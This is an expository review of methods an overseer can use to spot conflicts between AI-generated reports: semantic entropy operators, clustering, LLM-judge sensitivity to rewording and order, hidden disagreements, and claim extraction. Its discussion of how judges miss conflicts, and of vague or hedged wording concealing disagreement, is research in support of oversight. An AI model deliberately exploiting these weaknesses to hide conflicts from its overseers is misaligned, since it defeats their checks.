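Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have put their effort into the aggregator when the operator needed it more. Most new methods propose a new aggregator and borrow an operator built for another purpose. To show what goes wrong, they collected answers to factual questions and made pairs whose correct relation was known. They then compared three borrowed operators with one they had trained for this task. On this scale, a good operator gives low scores to pairs of different answers and high scores to pairs that match.

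| Pairs | Same answer? | Borrowed operator | Its average score | New operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer, and a copy with the key fact changed | No | General text embedding | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| A correct and an incorrect answer with the same last four words | No | Internal activations of a language model | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| The shortest and longest correct answers to a question | Yes | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
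| A correct sentence, and the bare reference answer | Yes | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

In one changed copy, Alfred Wallace replaces Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*, and the rest of the sentence stays the same. The 0.91 score for such pairs is a problem because the same embedding model gave only 0.36 to the pairs in the last row. It therefore rated contradictory sentences as much more alike than a sentence and its own short form. The activations fail because Hoche and colleagues read them at the last word of each answer, where they mostly reflect the words just before it. As a result, "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film" look almost identical.

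The NLI model's failures are more debatable. In one pair, the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one adds that he published the book in 1859. The short answer does not entail the date, so the NLI model correctly finds no entailment from the short answer to the long one. Hoche and colleagues count this as an error because the question asked only who wrote the book. That is reasonable for a quiz, but in a report on a dam, the extra detail could be what the overseer needs to check.

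The new operator is an embedding model that reads the question together with each answer. To train it, Hoche and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question ten times, and a larger model marked every answer as correct or incorrect. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect one. Each training example is a *triplet*: a correct answer a, another correct answer p, and an incorrect answer n to the same question. Training reduces the quantity

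max(0, s(a, n) − s(a, p) + 0.2)

which reaches zero once the two correct answers are closer to each other than the correct and incorrect ones are, by a margin of at least 0.2. If s(a, p) is 0.8 and s(a, n) is 0.7, for example, the penalty is 0.1.

Hoche and colleagues assume that all correct answers to a question mean the same, so no one has to label which ones do. The model learns to separate these from incorrect answers, which share the topic and often most of the wording, so it can do this only by using the fact that the question asks for. Training with incorrect answers to the same question gave an average AUROC of 0.759 for predicting errors. This dropped to 0.705 when the contrasting answers came from other questions, and to 0.650 without any contrasting answers, which was worse than not training at all. Removing the question from the input had a smaller effect, lowering the AUROC from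 0.759 to 0.742.

Hoche and colleagues then put the new operator into seven existing scoring methods and tested each on 18 combinations of a model and a dataset, half of which used questions about images. The score improved in 120 of the 126 comparisons. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726, and the best method reached 0.759. The new operator is also about 30 times faster, because it processes each answer once, whereas an NLI model processes every pair.

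This is good evidence that a better operator helps, but Hoche and colleagues compared theirs only with embeddings, activations and an NLI model, not with an LLM judge. Farquhar and colleagues had already preferred an LLM judge for whole sentences, and today's judges are far better than GPT-3.5. The test pairs in the table also came from the same collection of questions as the training data, which probably favours the new operator.

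The choice of cut-off matters almost as much as the choice of operator. Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision, so Hoche and colleagues counted two answers as the same when their score was above 0.5. For a version of semantic entropy that uses the share of answers in each cluster, raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average AUROC from 0.656 to 0.751, compared with 0.612 for the NLI operator. In the table, answers with the key fact changed scored 0.45 on average, and matching pairs of a sentence and a bare name scored 0.57. Both averages are close to 0.5, so many individual pairs of each kind probably fall on the wrong side of it.

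The largest obstacle to using this operator on reports is that its training assumes all correct answers to a question mean the same. This holds for questions with one target answer, such as "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" But two good reports on "What should the town do about the dam?" could make different true claims, and the same training method would teach the operator to ignore those differences.

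### When sameness does not carry over

The clustering procedure saves work by comparing a new answer with only one member of each cluster. This is safe if sameness is *transitive*, meaning that whenever X matches Y and Y matches Z, X also matches Z. Logical entailment in both directions is transitive, but a real operator's verdicts may not be, partly because any operator makes mistakes.

Another reason is that researchers often relax the test to avoid failures like the BSkyB case. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. *VISTA* (2026), which compares answers from models that process images and text, prompts the judge to ignore differences in level of detail. Either rule would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in one cluster, but can also break transitivity.

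Suppose that three answers say when workers finished the dam:

- X: "1958"
- Y: "the late 1950s"
- Z: "1959"

Under the relaxed rule, X matches Y and Y matches Z, but X contradicts Z. The five-step procedure can therefore group the same three answers differently depending on the order in which it processes them. If Y comes first, X and Z both match it, so all three form one group and the entropy is 0. If X comes first, Y joins it but Z does not, and the entropy is 0.64.

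Some researchers avoid this by comparing every pair and then taking *connected components*, so that any answers linked by a chain of matches form one cluster. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which measures how varied a model's responses are, uses this method because an LLM's judgements of similarity may not be transitive. *VISTA* uses it too. The result no longer depends on the order, but ten answers need 45 comparisons, each in both directions. The method also always puts X, Y and Z in one cluster, because Y links the other two, so the score doesn't reflect the contradiction between 1958 and 1959.

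Other versions fall between these two. *Propaganda AI* (2025) compares each answer with the one that started the cluster, as Farquhar and colleagues did. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a claim can join a cluster if it matches any member, and a second algorithm later breaks up the larger clusters. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives an LLM all the answers at once and asks it to number the groups. This always produces tidy clusters, but the LLM doesn't judge individual pairs, so nobody can check whether a group contains two answers that contradict each other.

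An overseer looking for conflicts may not need clusters. The table of pairwise comparisons already shows which answers conflict, provided that the operator reports contradictions separately. In the example, it would show one contradiction, between X and Z. Clusters are useful for summarising many answers in one number, but that number can obscure a contradiction between two answers.

### How well clusters match human judgement

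Few researchers have checked meaning clusters against human labels, and those who have mostly used short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their NLI model correctly judged whether answers meant the same 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which LLM judges were about 94% accurate on short factual questions. The judges' most common mistake was to treat equivalent long-winded refusals as different in meaning.

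McCabe and colleagues made a harder test. They had GPT-4 Turbo generate questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven", and a person removed duplicates and questions with only one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each of the remaining 131 questions 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. For questions where that person found several meanings, clusters based on an LLM judge agreed with the human sorting on 84% of pairs, and those based on an NLI model agreed on 85%.

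The results for questions where all 100 answers meant the same are more informative, because any disagreement there is a false split. The LLM judge separated 20% of the pairs and the NLI model 11%. With ten answers there are 45 pairs, and 20% of them is nine, which is what happens when one answer is wrongly separated from the other nine. The entropy would then be 0.33 instead of 0. A method that looks accurate pair by pair can therefore report noticeable disagreement where there is none. (The labels came from a single person, so some of the splits may be matters of opinion.)

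False merges cause the opposite error by lowering the score when answers differ. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) try to limit both errors without an NLI model. They sort embeddings of the answers into compact, well-separated groups, each with a *medoid*, a real answer from the middle of the group that a person can read. On short factual questions, the method predicted errors about as well as entailment clustering. But short factual answers usually differ in a name or a number. The medical instructions that Frias tested, where "administer" replaced "withhold", show why embeddings are risky for longer advice.

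### Agreement on a wrong answer, and differences without conflict

Low entropy shows only that the answers agree, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked separately at questions where every sampled answer fell into one cluster. In some datasets, nearly half of those unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is 0 for all such questions, so its AUROC among them is 0.5, the same as guessing. Ma and colleagues reached AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.67 by using the raw scores a model gives each word before turning them into probabilities. Those scores are often unavailable for commercial models.

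A good operator should give a high similarity to two wrong answers that say the same thing. Hoche and colleagues report that theirs gives 0.98 to "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France". This is a single example, and they never trained the operator on pairs of matching wrong answers. Because the operator only measures whether answers agree, an overseer needs other evidence that they are true.

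Asking a second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose five answers from one model put the spillway's flow at 400 cubic metres a second, and five from another put it at 250. Each model's answers have an entropy of 0, but all ten together have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools answers from several models before clustering them. Pooling can't reveal an error that all the models share, and Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that shared errors are common.

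High entropy is ambiguous too. Beethoven wrote several hundred pieces, so a model asked to name one could give ten different answers and be right each time. McCabe and colleagues therefore describe semantic entropy and similar scores as measures of diversity in meaning, not direct measures of error. Answers in separate clusters may contradict each other, differ in detail, or mention different things.

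Part of this ambiguity arises because an NLI model distinguishes "contradiction" from "neutral", but the clustering rule treats both as a failure to match. *Kernel language entropy*, another aggregator, can keep the distinction. In the version that McCabe and colleagues tested, each direction of a comparison scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The two BSkyB answers would therefore get 1.5 out of 2, and two answers that give different years would get 0. Kernel language entropy ranked among the top three of the eleven methods they compared for predicting errors, while semantic entropy ranked seventh or lower. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the treatment of neutral pairs may not fully explain the gap.

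### Why one verdict fails for a long answer

Suppose that two reports each make 20 claims on the same 20 points, and that each pair of claims has a 95% chance of matching, independently of the others. The whole reports match only if all 20 pairs do, and the chance of that is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

With 60 claims, it falls to about 5%. Real claims aren't independent, and if mismatches tend to occur together, more reports will match completely. Even so, one small difference, or one mistake by the operator, is enough to separate two reports that agree on nearly everything. *Intent Factored Generation* abandons two-way entailment because, with longer texts, it counts even very similar responses as distinct. If ten reports all fall into separate clusters, the entropy is 2.30 whether they differ in a rounded number or in whether the dam is about to fail.

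A looser test can instead miss real disagreements. *VISTA* prompts the judge to decide whether the "core claim" of one response covers that of the other, which makes sense when a response has one main point. A report with 20 claims may have several. If two reports agree on 19 points but give different figures for the spillway, a judge that looks for the overall message could reasonably call them the same, and the overseer would not learn that the figures differ.

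A stronger operator would make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to return one verdict on two texts that agree in some places and conflict in others. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that longer passages "might only agree partially", and they broke short biographies into separate claims before applying semantic entropy.

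## How wording creates or conceals disagreement

Wording can cause two opposite errors when texts are compared. *False disagreement* occurs when a detector reports a conflict between texts that differ only in phrasing, order, length or level of detail. *False agreement* occurs when it misses a real conflict because the wording is similar. Reducing one error can increase the other. For example, a judge told to ignore phrasing will raise fewer false alarms, but it may also miss conflicts that depend on a single word.

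### Disagreement created by the scoring method

Counting shared words is a crude way to compare two answers. In an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), "The early Polish state" and "Poland" score zero because they have no word in common. The paper treats them as the same answer, although a historian might distinguish between them.

Researchers had often found that rewording a prompt changes a model's test score. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this apparent instability comes from rigid scoring rather than from the models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, three with multiple-choice questions and three with free-text answers. They presented each question under 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question itself. The models always chose the most likely next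 word, so random sampling cannot explain much of the variation.

Hua and colleagues then compared rigid scoring methods with an LLM judge. The rigid methods scored multiple-choice answers using the probabilities the model gave to the options, and answers to questions about stories by counting words shared with the reference answer. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response had the same meaning as the correct answer.

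The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and may be a misprint for 0.017. The ranking of four open models also became steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

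An LLM judge isn't always necessary. On competition mathematics, a program that simplified expressions before comparing them gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. Rigid scoring causes trouble when it treats equivalent answers as different, and in mathematics a program can often recognise that they are equivalent.

Despite these results, rewording a prompt can still change some answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, and for 48% on GPQA Diamond, some answers were right and others wrong. A single marking error can put a question in this second group, so the 27% and 48% figures may be somewhat too high. However, this measure counts two wrong answers as the same even if they contradict each other.

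Average accuracy can hide such changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, lowered GPT-4.1's share of correct answers only from 76.3% to 73.7%. But if rewording makes 10 out of 100 answers wrong and corrects 10 others, accuracy stays the same even though 20 answers have changed. The paper therefore also measures changes in each direction. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a model to write rewordings that lead to wrong answers, and finds that even larger models get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly. Because these rewordings are written to cause errors, failure rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

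An overseer comparing two models should therefore send both of them exactly the same question. If the wording differs, the reports may really conflict, but the overseer can't tell whether the models or the questions caused the conflict.

### The judge's own sensitivity to wording

An LLM judge's verdict can also change when somebody rewords its prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items that people had already labelled. Each item came with two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

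To separate the effect of wording from a judge's ordinary noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated the same prompt and calculated

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep

JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score. JSS_para is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict under both wordings, and JSS_rep is the share on which it gives the same verdict when an identical prompt is repeated. If JSS_para minus JSS_rep is negative, rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does.

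| What the judge decides | Possible verdicts | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|
| How well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | −0.057 |
| Which of two responses is better | A or B | −0.045 |
| Which of two passages better answers a query | A or B | −0.034 |

Rewording therefore changed the verdict on about 18 more summaries per 100 than repetition did. Much of this comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more chances to move by one point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 0.074. None of the four tasks involves judging whether two texts conflict, but the result suggests that a judge will be steadier if it answers "conflict" or "no conflict" than if it rates severity from 1 to 5.

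Subtracting a judge's agreement with itself after rewording from its agreement on identical prompts can make a noisy judge look stable. On summaries, Claude Haiku agreed with itself 99.8% of the time on identical prompts and 79.2% after rewording, a loss of 20.6 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, because it was already inconsistent on identical prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from results where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

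Several judges came from the same company and probably share weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the losses on summaries and factual statements were clearly larger than 0.02, the smallest effect that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider important in practice. They also did not have anyone independently confirm that the paired instructions require the same judgement, so some of the measured instability could be a sensible response to a change in meaning.

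*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The study gave five judge models an established evaluation prompt and four rewordings of it. When a judge received the same prompt five times at near-zero temperature, agreement among its verdicts, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89. Agreement fell to 0.24 across the rewordings.

That drop probably overstates the problem. The paper's breakdown by model gives an average kappa of 0.40 across rewordings, and kappa was only 0.39 when the judges received an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.7. By these figures, rewording changed the judges' verdicts about as much as sampling did. That is still a serious weakness, since ten people who rated answers under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

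Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question. One asks whether a response is "understandable", and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which could be a higher standard. People who compared the prompts in pairs rated how closely the tasks matched, and the average score was 76 out of 100.

Average kappa varied widely with the type of judgement. It was 0.69 for deciding whether the evidence supported an answer, 0.47 for correctness and 0.26 for the overall quality of a reply in a conversation. Looking for conflicts is more like checking an answer against evidence than rating its quality, so conflict judges may score higher than the headline figure. Newer judges may also do better. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent model, was the most stable of the 16 judges with usable results on all four *JudgeSense* tasks.

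### Repeating, rewording and swapping

These experiments suggest a simple way to test a conflict judge before relying on it:

1. Run the same prompt twice on each pair of reports, to measure the judge's ordinary noise.
2. Reword the instructions while keeping both reports exactly the same.
3. Return to the original instructions and swap the order of the reports.

Suppose a judge gives the same verdict on 96 of 100 pairs when rerun unchanged, on 88 after rewording, and on 80 after the order of each pair is swapped. Rewording then lowers consistency by 8 percentage points beyond the judge's noise, and swapping the order lowers it by 16.

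What counts as a stable verdict after a swap depends on the question. A judge that prefers the first answer should prefer the second once they change places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) therefore counts a verdict J on answers A and B to question Q as inconsistent when

J(Q, A, B) ≠ −J(Q, B, A)

where the minus sign reverses the preference. Three small judges failed this test on between 25% and 76% of pairs. Conflict is symmetric, because if A conflicts with B, then B conflicts with A. A conflict judge should give the same verdict in both orders, so the test for it has no minus sign.

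The order in which answers appear still affects AI judges when the answers are long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged pairs of answers in both orders and chose the same position both times for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset. The effect varies greatly even between related models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least biased judge that Norman and colleagues tested, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 percentage points off.

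Repeating a prompt will not reveal this bias. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tested judges of edited images, found that Qwen3.5 reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when given the same comparison again and 60.9% when the order changed. A majority vote over repeated runs will not correct for wording either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. On average, 11 runs were enough for the majority verdict to match that of all 50 with 95% probability, but rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases he tested.

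*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines these controls, obtaining six verdicts from each judge by using both orders with each of three sets of instructions. But one set is deliberately stricter than the standard one, so a changed verdict may reflect the stricter standard rather than an unstable judge.

An overseer would do better to keep pairs whose verdicts change with the prompt or the order of the texts, and label them "unsettled", than to drop them, since some may contain conflicts that are hard to recognise. Subasic and colleagues found that verdicts backed by more than half of five prompts matched human scores better than an average over all five did. But for tasks with more than two possible scores, 41% of the items never reached such a majority. Dropping them probably explains part of the improvement, because the remaining items are likely to be easier. *Pair Difficulty Matters*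 (2026) similarly finds that order matters mostly when two texts are close in rank.

A judge that always answers "no conflict" would pass all of these tests because its answer never changes, but it would be useless. The test set should therefore include pairs with known answers, such as a report and a faithful rewording of it, and the same report and a copy in which the spillway's capacity has changed.

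### Agreement in words only

False agreement is harder to detect because the text may contain no sign of it. Suppose both dam reports include the sentence "The town should inspect the wall before refilling the reservoir." One model used "inspect" to refer to a walk along the top, and the other used it to refer to sending divers to examine the base. No word in the sentence is obviously ambiguous, and any test for sameness of meaning would classify the reports as agreeing.

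Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, studied this problem in conversations. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging it, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version based on the language Lua, but the engineer prepares for modern PyTorch.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write conversations around disagreements chosen in advance, because real transcripts aren't labeled with their hidden disagreements. The model first created two participants, each with private goals and assumptions, and two to four points they would understand differently. It then wrote a conversation that touched on every point without letting either speaker explain what they meant. The test set contains 300 of these conversations, covering fields such as medicine, law and software engineering.

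The detection method works in four steps:

1. A model reads the conversation and the participants' public profiles, and writes multiple-choice questions about what they seem to have agreed.
2. Each participant answers separately. In the test set, Gemini 3 Flash plays both participants and knows each one's private assumptions.
3. A program marks every question on which the two chose different options.
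4. GPT-5.4 removes questions where the difference is trivial, repeated or already discussed in the conversation.

Multiple-choice options let a program find differing answers without interpreting free text. The difficult part is writing a question for which the two understandings lead to different options.

Liu and colleagues scored each method by *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. GPT-5.4 scored 49.5% with this method, 32.2% when simply asked to list the hidden disagreements, and 9.7% when asked to pick the four most ambiguous expressions in each conversation and write questions about them.

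The gap between 49.5% and 9.7% was much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.0% with the full method and 39.9% when it started from ambiguous expressions. GPT-5.4 chose relevant expressions about as often as Gemini did, but it tended to list general senses of a word, so both participants' meanings fell under the same option. Even so, looking for ambiguous words would be a poor general strategy, because only 24% of the planted disagreements came from a term with two meanings. Others concerned the standard for success, how much a task included or which method to use.

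The main obstacle was missing information. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the participants' private goals and assumptions, its F1 rose from 49.5% to 82.0%. They also trained a small model to write better questions. Using it in 18 real meetings with 43 participants, they found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed were real and had not come up in the discussion.

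Some of this also applies to reports written by separate models. An overseer can ask both models what the inspection must include and offer three choices: a walk along the top, an examination of the base, or both. If the models choose differently, their matching sentences conceal different advice. The overseer may also have information that the question-writer in the experiment lacked, such as each model's instructions, sources and written reasoning.

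The comparison is limited because people leave a meeting with an understanding that shapes what they do next, while a model may write "inspect the wall" without determining what the inspection would include. It may then choose an option only because it was asked to. Its choice shows how it interprets the sentence now, and another run might produce a different choice. Gemini's answers in the experiment were about 97% consistent over repeated runs, but it had a full description of each participant's assumptions. An overseer should therefore ask each model several times, with the options in different orders, before treating a difference as a conflict.

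Two models writing separate reports also don't talk to each other, so neither has accepted the other's wording. Teams of AI agents that discuss a task are closer to the original setting. Liu and colleagues tested a team of small models on HiddenBench, a test of group problem-solving. The team succeeded 24.6% of the time after ordinary discussion, 26.2% when the agents were asked to reconsider whether they still disagreed, and 35.4% when a model the researchers had trained asked questions that exposed remaining differences.

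### Hedges, vague terms and silence

Replacing precise claims with vague ones can remove conflicts between reports without bringing the models' estimates any closer together. If a strong claim entails a weaker one, everything that contradicts the weaker claim also contradicts the strong one, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, "The spillway passes 400 cubic metres a second" contradicts a report that gives 250, but changing it to "The spillway can carry a large flow" removes the contradiction because the new wording is compatible with both figures. A developer who rewards models for agreeing might therefore get vaguer reports.

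Hedges can have the same effect, and detectors treat them inconsistently. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested whether medical models that read images changed their yes-or-no answers when somebody reworded a question. A program looked for words such as "present" and "absent", and excluded the responses it could not classify, which were between 3.2% and 8.7% of the total. Many of those were hedges, such as "possibly" or "cannot determine", so a change from "yes" to "cannot determine" would not count as a change.

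Comparing hedges is unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research that found considerable inconsistency in models' hedging words, so "may have cracked" could express different degrees of doubt in two reports. A missing hedge is also weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but using hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones gave an AUROC of only 0.56. Asking both models for a probability makes a difference in their confidence visible, although the numbers may be no better founded than the words.

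When answers don't state their assumptions, they can hide a conflict or create a false one. *Wrong with Confidence* also gave models questions that didn't specify what they referred to. Only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. So two models asked "Is the dam safe?" may both answer "yes", one judging safety for this season and the other for the next fifty years, and comparing the texts would show no difference.

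Leaving a subject out can also hide a disagreement. Report A does not mention the east wall. The model that wrote it may have found no crack, or may never have considered the question. An overseer can ask the model whether the wall has cracked, with "I have no evidence either way" among the options. If it answers "no", the omission was hiding a disagreement.

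## Splitting a long answer into claims

Most methods for long answers first break each report into claims, to avoid giving one verdict on two whole reports. An LLM usually does the splitting and rewrites the text as it goes. A careless rewrite can create a conflict between the reports or remove one.

A claim has to be checkable, or there is nothing to be right or wrong about. A reader who sees the claim alone should be able to understand it. It also has to keep the hedges and conditions of the original, because these often decide whether two statements have shared reference. Suppose Report A on the dam had been a little fuller:

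> **Report A.** Contractors built the dam in 1958. Its spillway passes 400 cubic metres a second with the gates open, so it can probably carry a flood like the one in 1974. The town should keep the reservoir full until May unless forecasters expect heavy rain.

Here are two ways of splitting it:

| Careless split | Careful split |
|---|---|
| Contractors built the dam in 1958. | Contractors built the dam in 1958. |
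| The spillway passes 400 cubic metres a second. | With its gates open, the dam's spillway passes 400 cubic metres a second. |
| It can carry a flood like that of 1974. | With its gates open, the dam's spillway can probably carry a flood like that of 1974. |
| The town should keep the reservoir full. | Unless forecasters expect heavy rain, the town should keep the reservoir full until May. |

Suppose Report B gives 250 cubic metres a second with the gates shut, and advises lowering the reservoir if forecasters expect heavy rain. The reports are compatible. But if the careless extractor also drops Report B's conditions, it creates two false conflicts, one between 400 and 250 and the other between "keep the reservoir full" and "lower the reservoir".

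Some extraction prompts make this kind of error more likely. One in *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026), a paper on medical models, excludes "uncertainty hedges", which could turn "the wall may have cracked" into "the wall has cracked". A prompt in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) requires the extractor to copy the exact passage behind each claim, so a reader can check what the rewrite changed. But the same prompt also turns advice about one patient into a general rule. An instruction to give "this 80-year-old" nothing by mouth until stroke risk is cleared becomes a rule for any patient with a suspected mini-stroke. The general rule is easier to check against medical sources, but two reports about different patients could then seem to conflict.

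### How Claimify works

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe an extractor called Claimify. It takes a question and its answer, divides the answer into sentences, and gives an LLM each sentence along with the question and some of the surrounding text. The LLM then works in three stages:

1. It decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable. It drops the sentence if not, and rewrites a mixed sentence to keep only the checkable part.
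2. It looks for ambiguity. "They will update the policy next year" leaves open who "they" are, which policy and which year. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may credit each company with both advances or with one. If readers of the surrounding text would probably agree on one meaning, the LLM writes that meaning out. If not, it drops the sentence.
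3. It breaks the sentence into claims that stand alone, usually putting context that it has inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify for fact-checking, so an overseer looking for conflicts would need to change it. Claimify counts recommendations as uncheckable, so it would drop the advice to keep the reservoir full, which may be what the town most needs to compare. It also drops ambiguous sentences, along with any conflicts in them. The three models Metropolitansky and Larson tried dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason. Keeping those sentences and marking them as ambiguous would be better.

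### Coverage and missing context

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other extractors on 396 answers written by Microsoft Copilot. To measure *coverage*, they had an LLM divide each sentence into elements, label each element as checkable or not, and decide whether the extracted claims included it. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two checkable elements and one opinion. An extractor that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" includes the opinion but omits both numbers. It would still get a perfect score on a cruder measure that checks only whether the extractor found any claim in the sentence.

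*Decontextualisation* means adding enough context for a claim to stand alone. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people judge inconsistently how much is enough, so they test whether missing context changes the result of a fact-check. An LLM writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, a search engine finds evidence for each version, and they compare the verdicts. For example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might come from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Without that context, a fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation of AI and wrongly reject the claim, so the context was necessary.

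| Extractor | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable elements covered | All elements handled correctly | Claims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 87.9% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 64.7% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 76.9% | 78.4% |

Claimify's main advantage is leaving out uncheckable material without losing much else. DnD covers more of the checkable content, but about one in nine of its claims does not follow from the source.

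Coverage matters more for finding conflicts than these figures suggest, because a detector needs both sides of a conflict. If an extractor covers 87.6% of the checkable elements in each report, and its omissions in the two reports are independent, it will capture both sides about 77% of the time (0.876²). VeriScore's 56.1% coverage would give about 31%.

The context test is less helpful here. The four extractors get similar results on it, and a claim also passes if the search finds no support for either version. A more serious problem is that the careless claim about the spillway would probably pass. A web page giving 400 cubic metres a second with the gates open supports the claim with or without the condition, so the fact-check gives the same verdict. The missing condition matters only when someone compares the claim with Report B. A better test for this purpose would compare both versions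 with the other report and see whether the verdict changes.

### Errors that extraction adds

When researchers check extracted claims by hand, they find few invented claims but more small distortions. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates long answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 passages and found problems in 11; in five of those, splitting had slightly changed the meaning. Correcting all 11 barely changed the paper's factual scores, but such errors matter more when detecting conflicts. At that rate, two reports of 60 passages each would contain about five altered meanings, which could outnumber the real conflicts. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) inspected 50 sets of claims extracted by a small model. Twelve split one fact into redundant claims, eight left several facts joined, and three contained a claim that was not in the original answer.

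Smaller models mostly fail by leaving claims out. In *Peerify* (2026), which extracts claims from peer reviews, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 0.707 and GPT-5-mini had 0.915. Qwen3-4B's precision was 0.889, which together with its F1 implies that it missed about 40% of the claims. *Peerify* still used Qwen3-4B, partly because running a larger model on every review would have cost too much.

Finding claims in long documents is even harder. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) tested ten models on finding claims in the full filings companies make before selling shares to the public. No model had an F1 above 27.6%, although the models were much better at categorising claims that people had already identified. The scoring used passages chosen by annotators, so models lost marks for choosing other passages, even sensible ones. Still, an extractor that works well on one-page answers may not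 work on a thirty-page report.

### How large a claim should be

FActScore (2023) popularised splitting text into very small claims, called "atomic facts". According to *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), each atomic fact is a short sentence conveying one piece of information, and a text's score is the share of its facts that a reference source supports.

It is often unclear when a claim contains only "one piece of information". Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into a claim about each state, but someone could split it further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". People also split sentences differently. When trained raters divided sentences into statements for Chen and colleagues' *PROPSEGMENT*, the average F1 between two raters' lists was only 0.57.

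When claims are large, two answers may still agree on only part of a claim. Chen and colleagues compared documents on the same subject and found that 46% of the sentences in one had at least some support in the other. For about three-quarters of those sentences, the support was only partial. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a fact-checker that gives a three-part claim a single label can wrongly accept the whole claim, because strong evidence for two parts can outweigh evidence against the third.

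Very small claims lose context. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor", taken from a sentence that lists five professions. If another report yields "Katherine Ryan was a comedian", the two claims seem to disagree about her profession.

Splitting answers into small claims also increases the number of comparisons. Bouchard and colleagues wanted to compare every claim in one answer with every claim in ten others. At about 25 claims per answer, that takes 10 × 25², or 6,250, comparisons per question, roughly 25 times as many as comparing sentences. They decided this would take too much computation.

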